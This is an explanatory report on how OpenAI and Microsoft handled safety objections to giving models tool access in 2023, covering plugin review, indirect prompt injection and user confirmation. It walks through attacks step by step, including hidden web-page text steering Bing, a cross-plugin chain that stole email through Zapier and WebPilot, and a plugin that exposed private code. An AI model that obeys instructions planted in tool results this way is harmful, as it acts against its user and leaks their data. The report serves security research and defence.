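# Which safety objections OpenAI and Microsoft answered about tool access in 2023

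## What was connected in 2023, what critics feared, and what counts as an answer

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, the chat service that OpenAI launched in late 2022, runs on such models. For its first months it could only write text, its training data ended around September 2021, and a person had to carry out anything it suggested. During 2023 OpenAI and its backer Microsoft gave their models tool access, which is the ability to fetch web pages, run code or call outside services. Security researchers, AI safety researchers and some of the experts OpenAI had paid to test its models objected, and several of their objections were public before most paying customers could use the tools.

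### What the companies connected, and when

Microsoft introduced tool access first, and OpenAI followed within seven weeks. Most of the ChatGPT dates below are from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview of a new Bing search engine with a chat mode, Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model. The preview included an Edge browser with a sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open.
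- 23 March 2023: OpenAI announced *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) for a small group from a waitlist. The launch covered a web browser, Code Interpreter (a tool that runs Python code written by the model) and services from twelve outside companies, among them Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI at first called all of these plugins, but the word soon came to mean a third-party service that ChatGPT could call during a conversation once the user had switched it on.
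- 12 May 2023: OpenAI began opening browsing and plugins to every subscriber of ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, as an optional beta. The company counted more than 70 third-party plugins in a tweet that appears in Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023).
- 13 June 2023: in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) the company offered function calling to outside developers. A developer describes the functions of an application, and the model replies with the name of the one to run and the values to put into it.
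- 6 July 2023: OpenAI began rolling out Code Interpreter to all Plus subscribers. Three days earlier it had switched browsing off to fix a fault, and browsing stayed off until 27 September.
- 6 November 2023: in OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) the company let users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to outside services through "actions".
- 19 March 2024: OpenAI stopped new conversations with plugins. Existing ones ended on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum.

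The plugin store grew quickly. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) covers 268 plugins that were in the store on 6 June, less than four weeks after OpenAI had counted just over 70.

The closure in 2024 changed less than it might seem to. OpenAI gave the adoption of GPTs as its reason, in a message that the technology site KnowTechie quoted, and did not mention safety there. Developers could reuse a plugin's existing files to define an action, and Iqbal and colleagues describe the two as similar in structure. An objection to the way plugins worked therefore applied to GPTs too, unless OpenAI had changed the mechanism in the meantime. (The company has since revived the word: OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation covers a newer and different system.)

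### How a request becomes a plugin call

Two files define a plugin. The manifest is a short file describing the plugin to the user, the model and OpenAI, with a link to the API specification, which lists the operations the plugin offers and the data each one needs. Iqbal and colleagues traced the life of a call from OpenAI's documentation, using the plugin of the travel search company Kayak as their example. Someone looking for a flight would set off these steps:

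1. The user switches on the Kayak plugin. The platform adds a description of the plugin and its operations to the conversation, in text that the user does not see.
2. The user asks for flights from Boston to Lisbon on a certain date.
3. The model matches the question against the description and produces either an ordinary answer or a plugin call.
4. For a call, the model writes out a request that names the operation (here, a flight search) and fills in the data, such as the origin and the date. It may add details that the user never typed, such as the user's country and state.
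5. Software around the model sends the request to Kayak's server, which runs the search and sends back the results.
6. The platform puts the results into the conversation as text. The model reads them together with everything that came before and writes the reply that the user sees.

The model itself never connects to the network. MarcoCardoso (2023) made this clear in *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work* by building a working imitation four days after the launch. MarcoCardoso was then at Microsoft but had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's version. In the imitation, the model wrote a request in a fixed format, and a separate program recognised the format, sent the request and pasted the response back. Nothing in the model's instructions stopped it from writing requests to other addresses, so MarcoCardoso made the program block every address but one.

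A limit in the software at step 5 is more reliable than an instruction placed in the conversation at step 1, because it applies even if the model doesn't follow instructions. OpenAI used software limits in some places, for instance by restricting each plugin's traffic to the plugin's own web domain.

### Indirect prompt injection

The weak point is step 6. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the model follows instructions hidden in a page, file or tool result as if the user had given them.

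Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, describes a harmless case. The academic Mark Riedl added white text on a white background to his profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Human visitors couldn't see the text, but Bing read it when answering questions about Riedl and described him as a time travel expert. The people asking hadn't typed that instruction and had no way of knowing that someone else had.

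Willison, a software developer who had built a ChatGPT plugin himself, contrasts this with the older, direct kind of prompt injection, in which a user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. He used it to make a translation program answer in pirate English. Direct injection does little harm if only the attacker sees the result. Tools make injection more dangerous because the attacker and the victim are now different people and the output can be an action. For example, an assistant that can read and send a user's email might read a stranger's message containing instructions to forward the most interesting emails and delete the evidence.

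These risks were already publicly known when OpenAI launched plugins. Greshake and colleagues had shown that invisible text on a web page could make Bing Chat act against its user, and Willison (2023) had drawn attention to the demonstration on his blog on 1 March, three weeks before the launch.

### What OpenAI's own testers found

OpenAI had reached similar conclusions on its own. In the launch announcement OpenAI reported exercises by red teams, people who attack a product on the company's behalf in order to find its failures. Some worked for OpenAI and some came from outside. They found four kinds of trouble that a plugin could cause if OpenAI put no safeguards around it:

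- elaborate prompt injections,
- spam and fraud by email,
- ways round the model's safety restrictions, and
- misuse of the data that ChatGPT passed to the plugin.

OpenAI also raised broader concerns that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions and make fraudsters and abusers more capable, and that a model acting in new domains could do more damage through a mistake. It said it was responding by restricting risky plugin behaviour, showing users more clearly when and how a plugin was operating, and giving people access gradually. The announcement contains no success rates for the attacks and does not match each finding to a safeguard, so outsiders could not tell from it which problems OpenAI believed it had fixed.

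Microsoft had been less specific in February. It said its teams were working on misinformation, content blocking, data safety and harmful or discriminatory content, but its list did not include instructions hidden in web pages.

In its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI also acknowledged that its mitigations for GPT-4, which it released nine days before plugins, were limited and in some cases brittle. The card described work with more than 50 experts. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* and found a shared concern about connecting the model to outside sources through plugins. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, had given GPT-4 access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He was then able to use it to identify a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and find somewhere to have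 it made. OpenAI used the finding to keep such results out of the public version. Another tester, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, said that plugins risked leaving humans "out of the loop" and asked for far more robust evaluations first. OpenAI replied that it took safety seriously and had tested plugins before launch. Many of the testers thought OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4 had been rigorous but were uneasy about what came next.

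### The objections

Some of the complaints of 2023 were about money or accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* dealt with the visits that websites stood to lose if ChatGPT read their pages for people, and TechCrunch recalled that WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing experiment of 2021, had sometimes quoted unreliable sources. The safety objections were these:

- Untrusted plugins: strangers write them, and a user has little means of telling a careful developer from a dishonest one.
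- Actions without consent: hidden text can set off an action that the user never asked for, as in Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, where a web page made ChatGPT fetch private email through a second plugin.
- Unsafe code: a program that the model writes and runs may affect systems outside the chat.
- Unsafe browsing: a model that opens web pages takes in whatever their authors put there, and may act on it.
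- Ignored reports: researchers told the companies about flaws and did not always get a repair, or even agreement that the flaw mattered.
- Autonomy: a model with tools may pursue goals over many steps without a person directing or able to stop it, a use that the LessWrong post *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* called "much more viable" after June 2023.
- Lost containment: keeping a model cut off from the outside world is a safeguard in its own right, and connecting the model gives that safeguard up.

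### Four questions for judging an answer

An "answer" to any of these could be a sentence in a blog post or a block in the software that no plugin can get past. Four questions separate them:

1. Did the company acknowledge the objection?
2. Did it announce a rule or control to meet it?
3. Did the platform enforce that rule or control?
4. Did the rule or control hold up when people outside the company tested it?

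A company can do well on acknowledgement and announcement and still leave its users exposed, because both consist of statements the company chooses to publish. Enforcement requires staff or software to apply the rules every day, including to developers who would rather skip a step. In an outside test, someone from outside the company looks for cases the designers missed.

The function calling announcement is an example of the gap. In it, OpenAI clearly acknowledged that untrusted data from a tool's output can instruct the model to perform unintended actions. It responded with advice to developers, who could protect themselves by taking information only from trusted tools and asking the user to confirm before sending an email, posting online or buying something. But the developer's application runs the function, so a confirmation step exists only if the developer has built one.

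Plugins had rules, but it is unclear how well OpenAI enforced them. *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation that required developers to build a confirmation step for certain requests. Iqbal and colleagues listed this and other requirements, judged them a step in the right direction but insufficient, and suggested that OpenAI did not fully enforce even these. Their evidence of incomplete enforcement was a mixture of online anecdotes and some developers' experience. It is enough reason not to assume that the published rules worked, but it does not show how often they failed.

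The results of outside testing also need careful interpretation. Willison argues that a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks is not a security measure, because an attacker will search for the other 5 per cent and probably share what they find. A single successful attack therefore deserves real weight as evidence that a control can fail, but it reveals little about how often ordinary users were harmed. Iqbal and colleagues read the plugins' files, tried out the suspicious ones and recorded what those plugins could do, but they did not mount attacks. Their analysis ran from 6 June to 31 July 2023, so it cannot show whether a safeguard added in November worked. If nobody outside the company tried to break a control, the lack of a known failure is very weak evidence that the control worked.

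A company may also dismiss a report and later fix the flaw without comment, which treats the researcher poorly but protects the user. Enforcement and test results therefore count for more than acknowledgement when they conflict with it.

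## Reviewing third-party plugins before users could install them

A plugin's developer, usually a stranger to the user, wrote the hidden instructions for how the model should use the plugin. Critics objected that anyone who got a plugin into the store could instruct other people's assistants without those people knowing.

A plugin called AMZPRO, which helped Amazon sellers write product descriptions, is a mild example. In July 2023 Iqbal and colleagues switched it on and asked ChatGPT in Urdu to describe a pair of shoes. ChatGPT normally replies in the language of the question, but this time it used English for the whole session, although it never called the plugin. AMZPRO's developer had written in the plugin's description that ChatGPT should always reply in English. Another developer could have used a plugin's description to tell ChatGPT to pass on whatever the user typed.

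A determined user could often find such text. According to a post in the forum thread *What are the top 3 pain points for plugin developers?*, many plugins' definition files were public, and an outside site showed how developers had changed them. Someone who only wanted to book a flight was unlikely to read these files, so most users depended on OpenAI to read them. OpenAI's main answer to the objection was a review that every plugin had to pass before the public could install it.

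### From manifest to store

A developer began by writing the manifest. OpenAI included a sample for a to-do list plugin in its launch announcement. The sample has one name and description for people ("Manages your TODOs!") and another pair for the model, followed by the address of the API specification, the type of login, a logo, a link to legal information and a contact email.

The format allowed a plugin's description for users to differ from its description for the model. The shopping plugin Tira was presented to users as a seller of beauty products, but its description for the model mentioned only products in Tira's marketplace. When Iqbal and colleagues asked ChatGPT about groceries, it sent the question to Tira. The mismatch was probably due to carelessness, but a dishonest developer could deliberately offer users one service and describe a different one to the model.

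OpenAI's software then checked the plugin's web domain. The API specification had to be on the same domain as the plugin's manifest or on a subdomain of it, and the legal link and contact email had to belong to that domain. ChatGPT would send requests only to that domain or its subdomains. If the specification listed only servers on other domains, ChatGPT ignored them and used the domain that hosted the specification. OpenAI wanted to confine each plugin to resources that its developer controlled, so that nobody could register a plugin that operated someone else's service.

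The domain check could establish who controlled a domain, but not whether that person was honest or had created the plugin. On 7 June 2023 the store had two plugins called Upskillr with the same manifest text and API specification. One was on upskillr.ai and the other on bestviewsreviews.com, and only the first site was related to what the plugin did. Both could pass the check, since each developer controlled the domain they used. Iqbal and colleagues tried the second plugin and got no response from its server, so they could not tell whether its developer meant harm.

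At this stage the plugin was "in development", and only a few people could use it. OpenAI's *Plugin review process* (2023), which survives in a bilingual copy on the Chinese developer site CSDN, lists three states:

| State | Developers who could use it | Ordinary users who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| In development | 15 | 0 |
| Approved | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Banned | 0 | 0 |

The 15-person limit was a real safeguard because even a harmful unreviewed plugin could reach only a few developers, who had reason to know that nobody had vetted it.

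To reach more than 15 users, a developer had to submit the plugin for review. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI reviewed plugins in batches, mostly by hand, and told developers to expect a reply 14 days after the batch's deadline. It said the review was meant to ensure that plugins were safe, useful and pleasant to use. In the short term, though, it prioritised plugins that offered "new, magical experiences", and one category it favoured was plugins that combined well with others. Favouring these plugins created a security risk, because all the plugins a user had switched on shared one conversation, where text from one could affect how the model used the rest.

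OpenAI also had a written rule that directly addressed the objection. A developer quoted it in the forum thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*. Developers could not put "irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions" into the manifest, the API specification or the plugin's responses. The ban included telling the model to avoid other plugins and trying to steer its behaviour. In one example from OpenAI's accompanying advice, a to-do plugin's description could state that the plugin adds, removes and views tasks, but it should not tell ChatGPT to offer the plugin whenever someone mentions a plan. Other rules covered encrypted connections, logins and a confirmation step before changes to a user's data.

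OpenAI could ban an approved plugin or remove it from the store, as it did with Chat with Code, and it warned developers that it would remove plugins that changed. A resubmitted plugin lost its approved status until OpenAI had reviewed the new version. In the meantime, users saw a red shield and the word "unverified", which some took for a malware warning, according to the thread *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*. On the blog atomic14, the developer of a chess plugin described losing users in May 2023 while the plugin was temporarily unverified, and fewer came back afterwards. Developers therefore had a good reason to avoid resubmitting, and they could change a great deal without doing so.

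### What a developer could change after approval

OpenAI kept its own copy of the manifest, and to replace it the developer had to go through the store's "Develop your own plugin" procedure again. In the thread *What to do if your plugin is rejected, find help*, a developer complained that OpenAI had rejected a plugin for having the word "plugin" in its description, when the word was nowhere in the current file. OpenAI still held a very early version because the developer had edited the file many times since then but had never loaded it again.

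OpenAI treated the API specification differently. According to the documentation quoted in the same thread, ChatGPT fetched the latest specification each time it made a request, so a change reached users at once. Yet the specification contained text that the model read and acted on, just as the manifest did, and it determined what data the model sent. The to-do plugin shows what this made possible:

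1. The developer submits a plugin with one operation, "add a task". The operation needs one piece of data, described as the text of the task. A reviewer types "buy milk", the server receives "buy milk", and OpenAI approves the plugin.
2. A week later the developer adds a second piece of data to the API specification, described as everything the user has said so far, so that the plugin can sort tasks by subject. The manifest stays the same, so there is nothing to resubmit.
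3. A user who has been discussing a medical problem with ChatGPT asks it to add "call the clinic" to the list. ChatGPT fetches the new specification, and the model fills in both pieces of data.
4. The request goes to todo.example, as it always has, and passes the domain check. The developer now has the conversation about the medical problem, and ChatGPT can give the user the same reply as before ("I've added that to your list").

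The developer could also change the program on the server without changing either file. If the server's response to "call the clinic" included an instruction to ask for the user's date of birth and save it as another task, the model might well comply. This is an indirect prompt injection, and nobody could have found it by reading the plugin's files.

In the thread about unverified plugins, a developer proposed that OpenAI keep serving a saved copy of the approved version until it had reviewed the new one. Someone writing as a member of OpenAI's staff replied that this wasn't really possible, because developers could change the code on their servers and calls based on an old copy of the specification would then fail. The same person defended the red shield by saying that OpenAI had not checked the new version and that the developer might have changed it in ways that broke the rules.

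The technical point was correct, but OpenAI could still have required developers to keep the approved version of a plugin working until it approved the next one. Iqbal and colleagues went further and suggested that OpenAI host the plugins' code itself, which would let it review every update and stop a plugin's behaviour from changing while people were using it.

OpenAI may have monitored API specifications after approval. Developers disagreed about this in *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note*, a thread started by Cosmin. One wrote that others had lost their place in the store after changing a specification, but another had seen no proof of that and had changed one without consequences. Several had noticed that Zapier, a service that links applications, seemed to generate a specification for each user based on the automations that person had set up. If they were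 right, no reviewer could have read a particular user's version in advance.

### What Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner found in the store

The most thorough outside study of the results of OpenAI's review is by Iqbal and colleagues. They first listed ways that users, plugins and the platform could attack one another, drawing on known attacks against browsers, phones and smart-home devices. They then manually recorded what each of the store's 268 plugins did, whether it required a linked account and what data it collected, and tested any that looked capable of an attack on the list. They revised the list as they went and added a few plugins from later dates to the study.

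These are their main counts:

| What the plugin had the potential to do | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or private key to the user's server |
| Take over the user's account at another service | 27 | The duplicate Upskillr could pass for the original |
| Harvest the user's data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the user's conversation |
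| Manipulate the user | 37 | None described in detail |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO set the language of every reply |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Jio received requests from users who had asked for Tira |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia received travel questions while two rival plugins were switched on |

The three largest groups each made up 10 to 14 per cent of the plugins in the store. A plugin could belong to more than one group, so adding the figures could count some plugins more than once.

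The counts measure what plugins could do, not whether their developers meant harm. Iqbal and colleagues stress that a risky plugin might be the result of a bug, poor security habits, a badly defined interface, or the platform's inability to offer anything safer. Several of the plugins could hardly have worked without the access that put them on the list. PDF Exporter, for example, had to receive conversations to turn them into PDF files. The problem was that nothing limited what it received. In the researchers' test, ChatGPT sent it a conversation containing login credentials, although the plugin's privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information.

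Developers could receive personal data even when they tried to avoid it. The developer of Magic, a plugin that could arrange travel, had instructed ChatGPT not to ask users for their names or email addresses. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health details before they mentioned travel, and ChatGPT included these in its request to Magic. A reviewer reading Magic's files would have seen the developer's sensible precaution but no sign that the plugin could still receive this data.

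The figure of 37 for manipulation is the hardest to interpret, because the category ranges from showing the most profitable flight first to giving false information. The paper also doesn't work through an example of manipulation, as it does for stolen credentials and copied plugins. The figures for account hijacking and data harvesting are better supported, because the paper names plugins and includes records of the conversations.

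All the plugins in the official store were supposed to have passed OpenAI's review, so the study shows that the review let through plugins that asked people for passwords and private keys. It cannot show how many worse ones the review kept out. Iqbal and colleagues considered submitting a harmful plugin to test the review, but decided that the risk to real users was too great. They also thought they already knew enough about the process, because OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick had posted about personally testing hundreds of plugins, and they concluded that one person reviewed them all. The post is weak evidence for that, since OpenAI's Trust and Safety team also examined some submissions, but it does suggest that Kilpatrick had little time for each plugin.

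The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers responded that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI directed them to a separate feedback form for problems with the model itself, such as ignored instructions, and they used it. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

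OpenAI's reply could be true without answering the objection. The user is the victim in the largest groups, which were account hijacking, data harvesting and manipulation. A plugin could collect its users' passwords even if OpenAI's own systems were secure.

### Strict with some developers, lenient with others

OpenAI's rejections suggest that the review was more than a formality. A developer named Cosmin had built an assistant that scanned websites for weaknesses, with the user's permission. After seven days OpenAI turned it down, saying only that the Trust and Safety team had not approved it. Cosmin's records showed that nobody on the team had used the plugin. Other developers in the thread had little sympathy, since a tool that lets the public probe websites for weaknesses is an obvious thing to refuse. In *Has anyone else's plugin been escalated to OpenAI Trust and Safety team?*, another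 developer described waiting about 12 days, being asked for changes and giving up, partly because the safety demands made ambitious plugins difficult.

OpenAI's handling of Code Runner, a plugin that ran programs in more than 70 languages, is harder to defend. The plugin was already in the store when its developer resubmitted it with a new web address. Two weeks later OpenAI rejected it, saying it could not currently approve plugins that manage and execute code. The developer complained in *OpenAI Rejecting Code Execution Plugins for no reason* that two similar plugins remained in the store, although another poster doubted whether those ran code automatically. The developer then sent Kilpatrick a private message, and the problem was resolved without an explanation.

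Forum threads attract developers with a grievance and leave out the many whose plugins were approved smoothly. *ChatGPT Plugin Review*, on the site of the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, describes getting about eight approved in a few days. But Iqbal and colleagues' findings from the store support the complaint that OpenAI applied its rules unevenly. OpenAI did not allow the word "plugin" in a description and rejected the developer with the outdated manifest for using the word, yet the store included the online course provider edX, whose description had both "plugin" and "ChatGPT". PlaylistAI asked users for money, although OpenAI did not then allow developers to charge. A plugin called AI Agents sent the model a field named "instructions" with its results, despite the ban on instructions in responses.

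Expedia's plugin is the most telling case, because Expedia was one of OpenAI's launch partners. The plugin's description stated that ChatGPT "ALWAYS uses Expedia plugin" for any travel question. Iqbal and colleagues enabled it alongside plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which they preferred. In the thread about the steering rule, a developer had found more instructions inside Expedia's responses, including one never to mention other companies when passing on its results. Some of the instructions only concerned layout, and developers there reasonably argued that a plugin needs to include instructions for presenting its data, but that argument doesn't cover an order not to mention competitors. The developers asked OpenAI to clarify what it allowed, and the thread contains no answer from the company.

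OpenAI therefore enforced some of its rules, sometimes severely. It was strictest with plugins whose purpose looked dangerous, such as scanning websites or running code, and much more lenient about hidden text that steered the model, the subject of the objection.

### Less review for GPTs

When OpenAI replaced plugins with GPTs and their actions, it told developers that it might not review their GPTs at all, according to *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024), which Iqbal also co-wrote. OpenAI's rules still banned some things, including collecting passwords, but the company no longer promised that someone would check a GPT before the public could use it.

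The researchers collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, with 4,592 actions between them. That was too many to review by hand, so they sorted 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 descriptions of requested data into types themselves, then gave these to a language model as examples for classifying the rest. Another program compared the data each action requested with the action's privacy policy.

A fifth of the actions collected ten or more items of data. Of the GPTs, 9.1 per cent had actions that collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8 per cent of actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half disclosed more than half of it. These figures, like those in the plugin study, come from developers' specifications, so they do not show that anyone misused a password. The language model that did the sorting will also have made some mistakes.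 Nearly all the GPTs came from unofficial lists, with only 151 from OpenAI's own store, so the results reflect what OpenAI was willing to host more than what it chose to feature.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes the same gap more bluntly, stating that OpenAI does not regulate what the services behind actions collect and that users usually don't hear about it. OpenAI did have rules on the subject, but the share of GPTs collecting credentials suggests that many developers could ignore them without consequences. Wu and colleagues add that OpenAI had removed some rule-breaking GPTs only after somebody publicized them.

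### OpenAI's plugin directory in 2026

The plugins that OpenAI offers today are packages for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming agent. A package can contain written instructions called skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of describing tools to a model, and an MCP server does the work that a plugin's API specification and server did in 2023. OpenAI sets out the rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* and the procedure in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. As of late 2026 they cover nearly every problem that outsiders had found in the old store:

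| Problem in 2023 | Rule or control in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies of other developers' plugins, such as the second Upskillr | OpenAI verifies the identity of the developer or business, and bans impersonation and copycat designs |
| Hidden text that steers the model, as in AMZPRO and Expedia | Developers may not write text that overrides the platform's instructions, conceals behaviour or makes the model prefer one plugin |
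| Requests for passwords and private keys | Plugins may not collect them |
| Whole conversations sent to a plugin | Tools may not request the conversation history, and may ask only for the data they need |
| Specifications that seemed to differ from user to user | The developer must list every operation the model can call as a separate tool, so that OpenAI can review it |
| Unclear effects of a call | The developer must label each tool as read-only or not, destructive or not, and confined to a private account or open to the wider world |
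| Unreviewed changes to the API specification | OpenAI scans the server daily and holds back changes that fail its checks |

The review is also more demanding. A developer with an MCP server has to prove control of the domain by placing a code on it, and give OpenAI a working test account, a video, five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. An automated scan checks the tools before people review the submission. If Cosmin's records were right, OpenAI had rejected the website scanner without trying it, and the new materials at least make it easy for reviewers to try a plugin properly.

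The rules for updates matter most because they close the gap in the to-do example. Suppose the developer of a current to-do plugin adds a request for everything the user has said. OpenAI keeps giving the model the approved description of the tool until the new one passes its checks, and it holds the change if the checks flag it. A new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved version in the meantime. This is very close to the arrangement that the staff member said in 2023 was not really possible.

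Two weaknesses remain. A tool update that passes the automated checks goes live without human review, so protection depends on what the scanner catches. OpenAI also still cannot see the program on the developer's server. The scan evaluates the developer's description of a tool, but the server can start returning different text or handling data differently after the review. OpenAI's guidelines prohibit hidden side effects, but this does not help OpenAI detect them. The labels are also limited because developers assign them. OpenAI's automated review may challenge the labels, and OpenAI warns that they do not replace access controls or human confirmation of irreversible actions.

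There is some evidence that OpenAI enforces the new rules. Alpic's *Why your ChatGPT app is getting rejected*, a guide by a company that works with app developers, describes reviewers who compare the data a tool returns with its privacy policy and flag any field that seems to be about the user. Developers have also reported rejections for labels that did not match what a tool did. This is an improvement on 2023, when PDF Exporter could contradict its privacy policy and stay in the store. But these accounts come from people trying to pass the review honestly. To find out how often dishonest developers succeed, someone would have to survey the new directory, as Iqbal's and Wu's teams surveyed the old ones, or submit plugins built to deceive reviewers.

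OpenAI's review only partly answered the objection in 2023, because it approved plugins that broke OpenAI's own rules and let developers change the API specification after approval. The 2026 directory's rules largely address the second problem, but OpenAI still cannot see what a developer's server will do after the review.

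## Asking the user before an action with consequences

In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that plugins could perform "safe, constrained actions" in response to a user's "explicit request". But critics objected that a stranger's web page could make the model act in a user's accounts without their consent. They worried most about consequential actions, meaning those with effects outside the chat, such as sending an email, buying something or changing a file. OpenAI and Microsoft both adopted the remedy of asking the user first, but OpenAI took months to decide who should ask.

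### How a web page could operate a plugin

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the problem in May 2023 and described it in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red. In his first example, ChatGPT opened a web page containing instructions to search for flights and ran the search through Expedia's plugin, although the user had only asked to see the page.

An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a more powerful plugin. He chose Zapier, which gave ChatGPT access to a user's email, Google Drive and Slack, among other services. Plugins of this kind usually got their access through OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one service act in their account at another. Rehberger combined Zapier with WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages. The attack went like this:

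1. The attacker puts instructions for the model on a web page. Controlling some of the page's text is enough, so the attacker doesn't have to own the page.
2. The user, who has switched on both plugins, asks ChatGPT to read the page.
3. WebPilot returns the text, and the model follows the attacker's instructions as if the user had given them.
4. The model calls Zapier and receives the user's latest email.
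5. The model writes a summary of the email into a web address on the attacker's server, then has WebPilot open that address. The server now has the summary.

Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, an indirect prompt injection that makes the model call another plugin with the user's authority. The name comes from cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another system, such as one that changes the firewall settings on the visitor's home router. In both attacks the victim's own software sends the command, so the recipient has no obvious reason to refuse it. Zapier received the request from ChatGPT, which the user had authorised, and had no way to detect that a stranger had prompted it.

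Willison wrote that this was the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. It was a demonstration, and neither he nor Rehberger reported any victims. The user could have stopped it at step 4 or step 5 if either plugin or ChatGPT had asked for confirmation.

### Leaving the question to developers

OpenAI already required plugin developers to build a confirmation step for POST requests, according to Apidog's *The Open API is set as the Standard for ChatGPT Plugins*, a guide to plugins as they stood on 30 March 2023. POST requests are web requests meant to send or change information. In a to-do list plugin, the rule would normally have covered adding a task but not reading the list, which would normally use a GET request, the type meant to fetch information.

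The rule let developers choose how to ask for confirmation. One way was to write in the plugin's description that ChatGPT should check with the user first. The confirmation then depended on the model following that instruction, and an attacker could give it a different one. Rehberger had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes asked before acting, so he also told it not to ask in the text on his web page.

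Zapier fixed its plugin promptly after the demonstration and chose a stronger method. Users had to approve each request on Zapier's website, and Zapier authenticated the approval to check that it came from the user. Rehberger stressed the authentication because without it, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to open the approval link itself.

In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif worried that sending people to another website for every request made a plugin worse to use, and asked whether there was a middle ground for plugins that handled email. One person suggested looking at OpenAI's careers page. Another developer answered that any easy solution would already be in use.

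Rehberger thought OpenAI should solve the problem in ChatGPT, for all plugins at once. He proposed that, by default, one plugin should not be able to call another, especially for high-stakes operations. He also wanted users to see which plugin ChatGPT was about to call and what data it would send, and perhaps to edit the data first. The default block would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plugin review, which favoured plugins that combined well with others.

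### A rule for the plugin store

OpenAI told developers that it would not accept plugins into its store if they took actions without requiring the user's confirmation. Rehberger felt slightly responsible for the new rule and looked for plugins that broke it.

*Plugin Vulnerabilities*, from Embrace The Red, reports that 51 of the 445 approved plugins, about 11 per cent, used OAuth. The researcher focused on these because he reasoned that they probably acted on the user's behalf and might reach personal data. He tried some of them over a few weeks and found more that were open to cross-plugin request forgery. An attacker could use those plugins to read personal data, steal secrets or run code on other machines.

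Rehberger did not say how many plugins he tried, so his findings do not give a failure rate. Whether a plugin used OAuth is also only a rough guide to its risk. Some plugins that used it may have been harmless, while ChatSSHPlug, which Iqbal and colleagues found in the store, simply asked users for their server passwords.

His main example was Chat with Code, a plugin that worked with a user's code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. If the user had also switched on WebPilot, a web page could get Chat with Code to create new projects, steal private code and make every private project public. Chat with Code did not ask the user to confirm any of these actions.

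Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its rule. OpenAI might have approved Chat with Code for the store before writing the rule, but it then left Chat with Code there, and Rehberger had contacted the company about such problems at least four times.

OpenAI gave similar advice to developers who used function calling. In *OpenAI*, a short note on the June 2023 announcement, Willison observed that the company was acknowledging prompt injection without using the name. Leaving confirmation to these developers made more sense, because their own applications ran the functions and could pause to ask the user. With plugins, OpenAI's own software sent the request, so OpenAI could have required the user's agreement every time.

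OpenAI eventually removed the Chat with Code plugin because it did not require confirmation. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* describes a Reddit post by someone whose conversation with ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue, which is a public or private note attached to a project. The person had switched on Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links, and this seems to have been an accident, not an attack. OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours after the story reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News.

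OpenAI could therefore enforce the rule within hours when a case attracted attention. Rehberger had already published a more serious problem with the same plugin, and the plugin had stayed in the store. He warned that other plugins were still vulnerable.

### Moving the question into ChatGPT

For GPT actions, the successors to plugins, ChatGPT itself asked the user before an action with consequences. OpenAI's undated documentation, *Production notes on GPT Actions*, describes a setting, `x-openai-isConsequential`, that a developer can add to any operation in the API specification. lornajane's *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* explained how to add the setting while actions were still new, so OpenAI probably introduced it with actions or soon afterwards.

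| Developer's setting | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| True | Asks every time |
| False | Asks, but offers an "always allow" button |
| None, for a GET request | Treats the operation as false |
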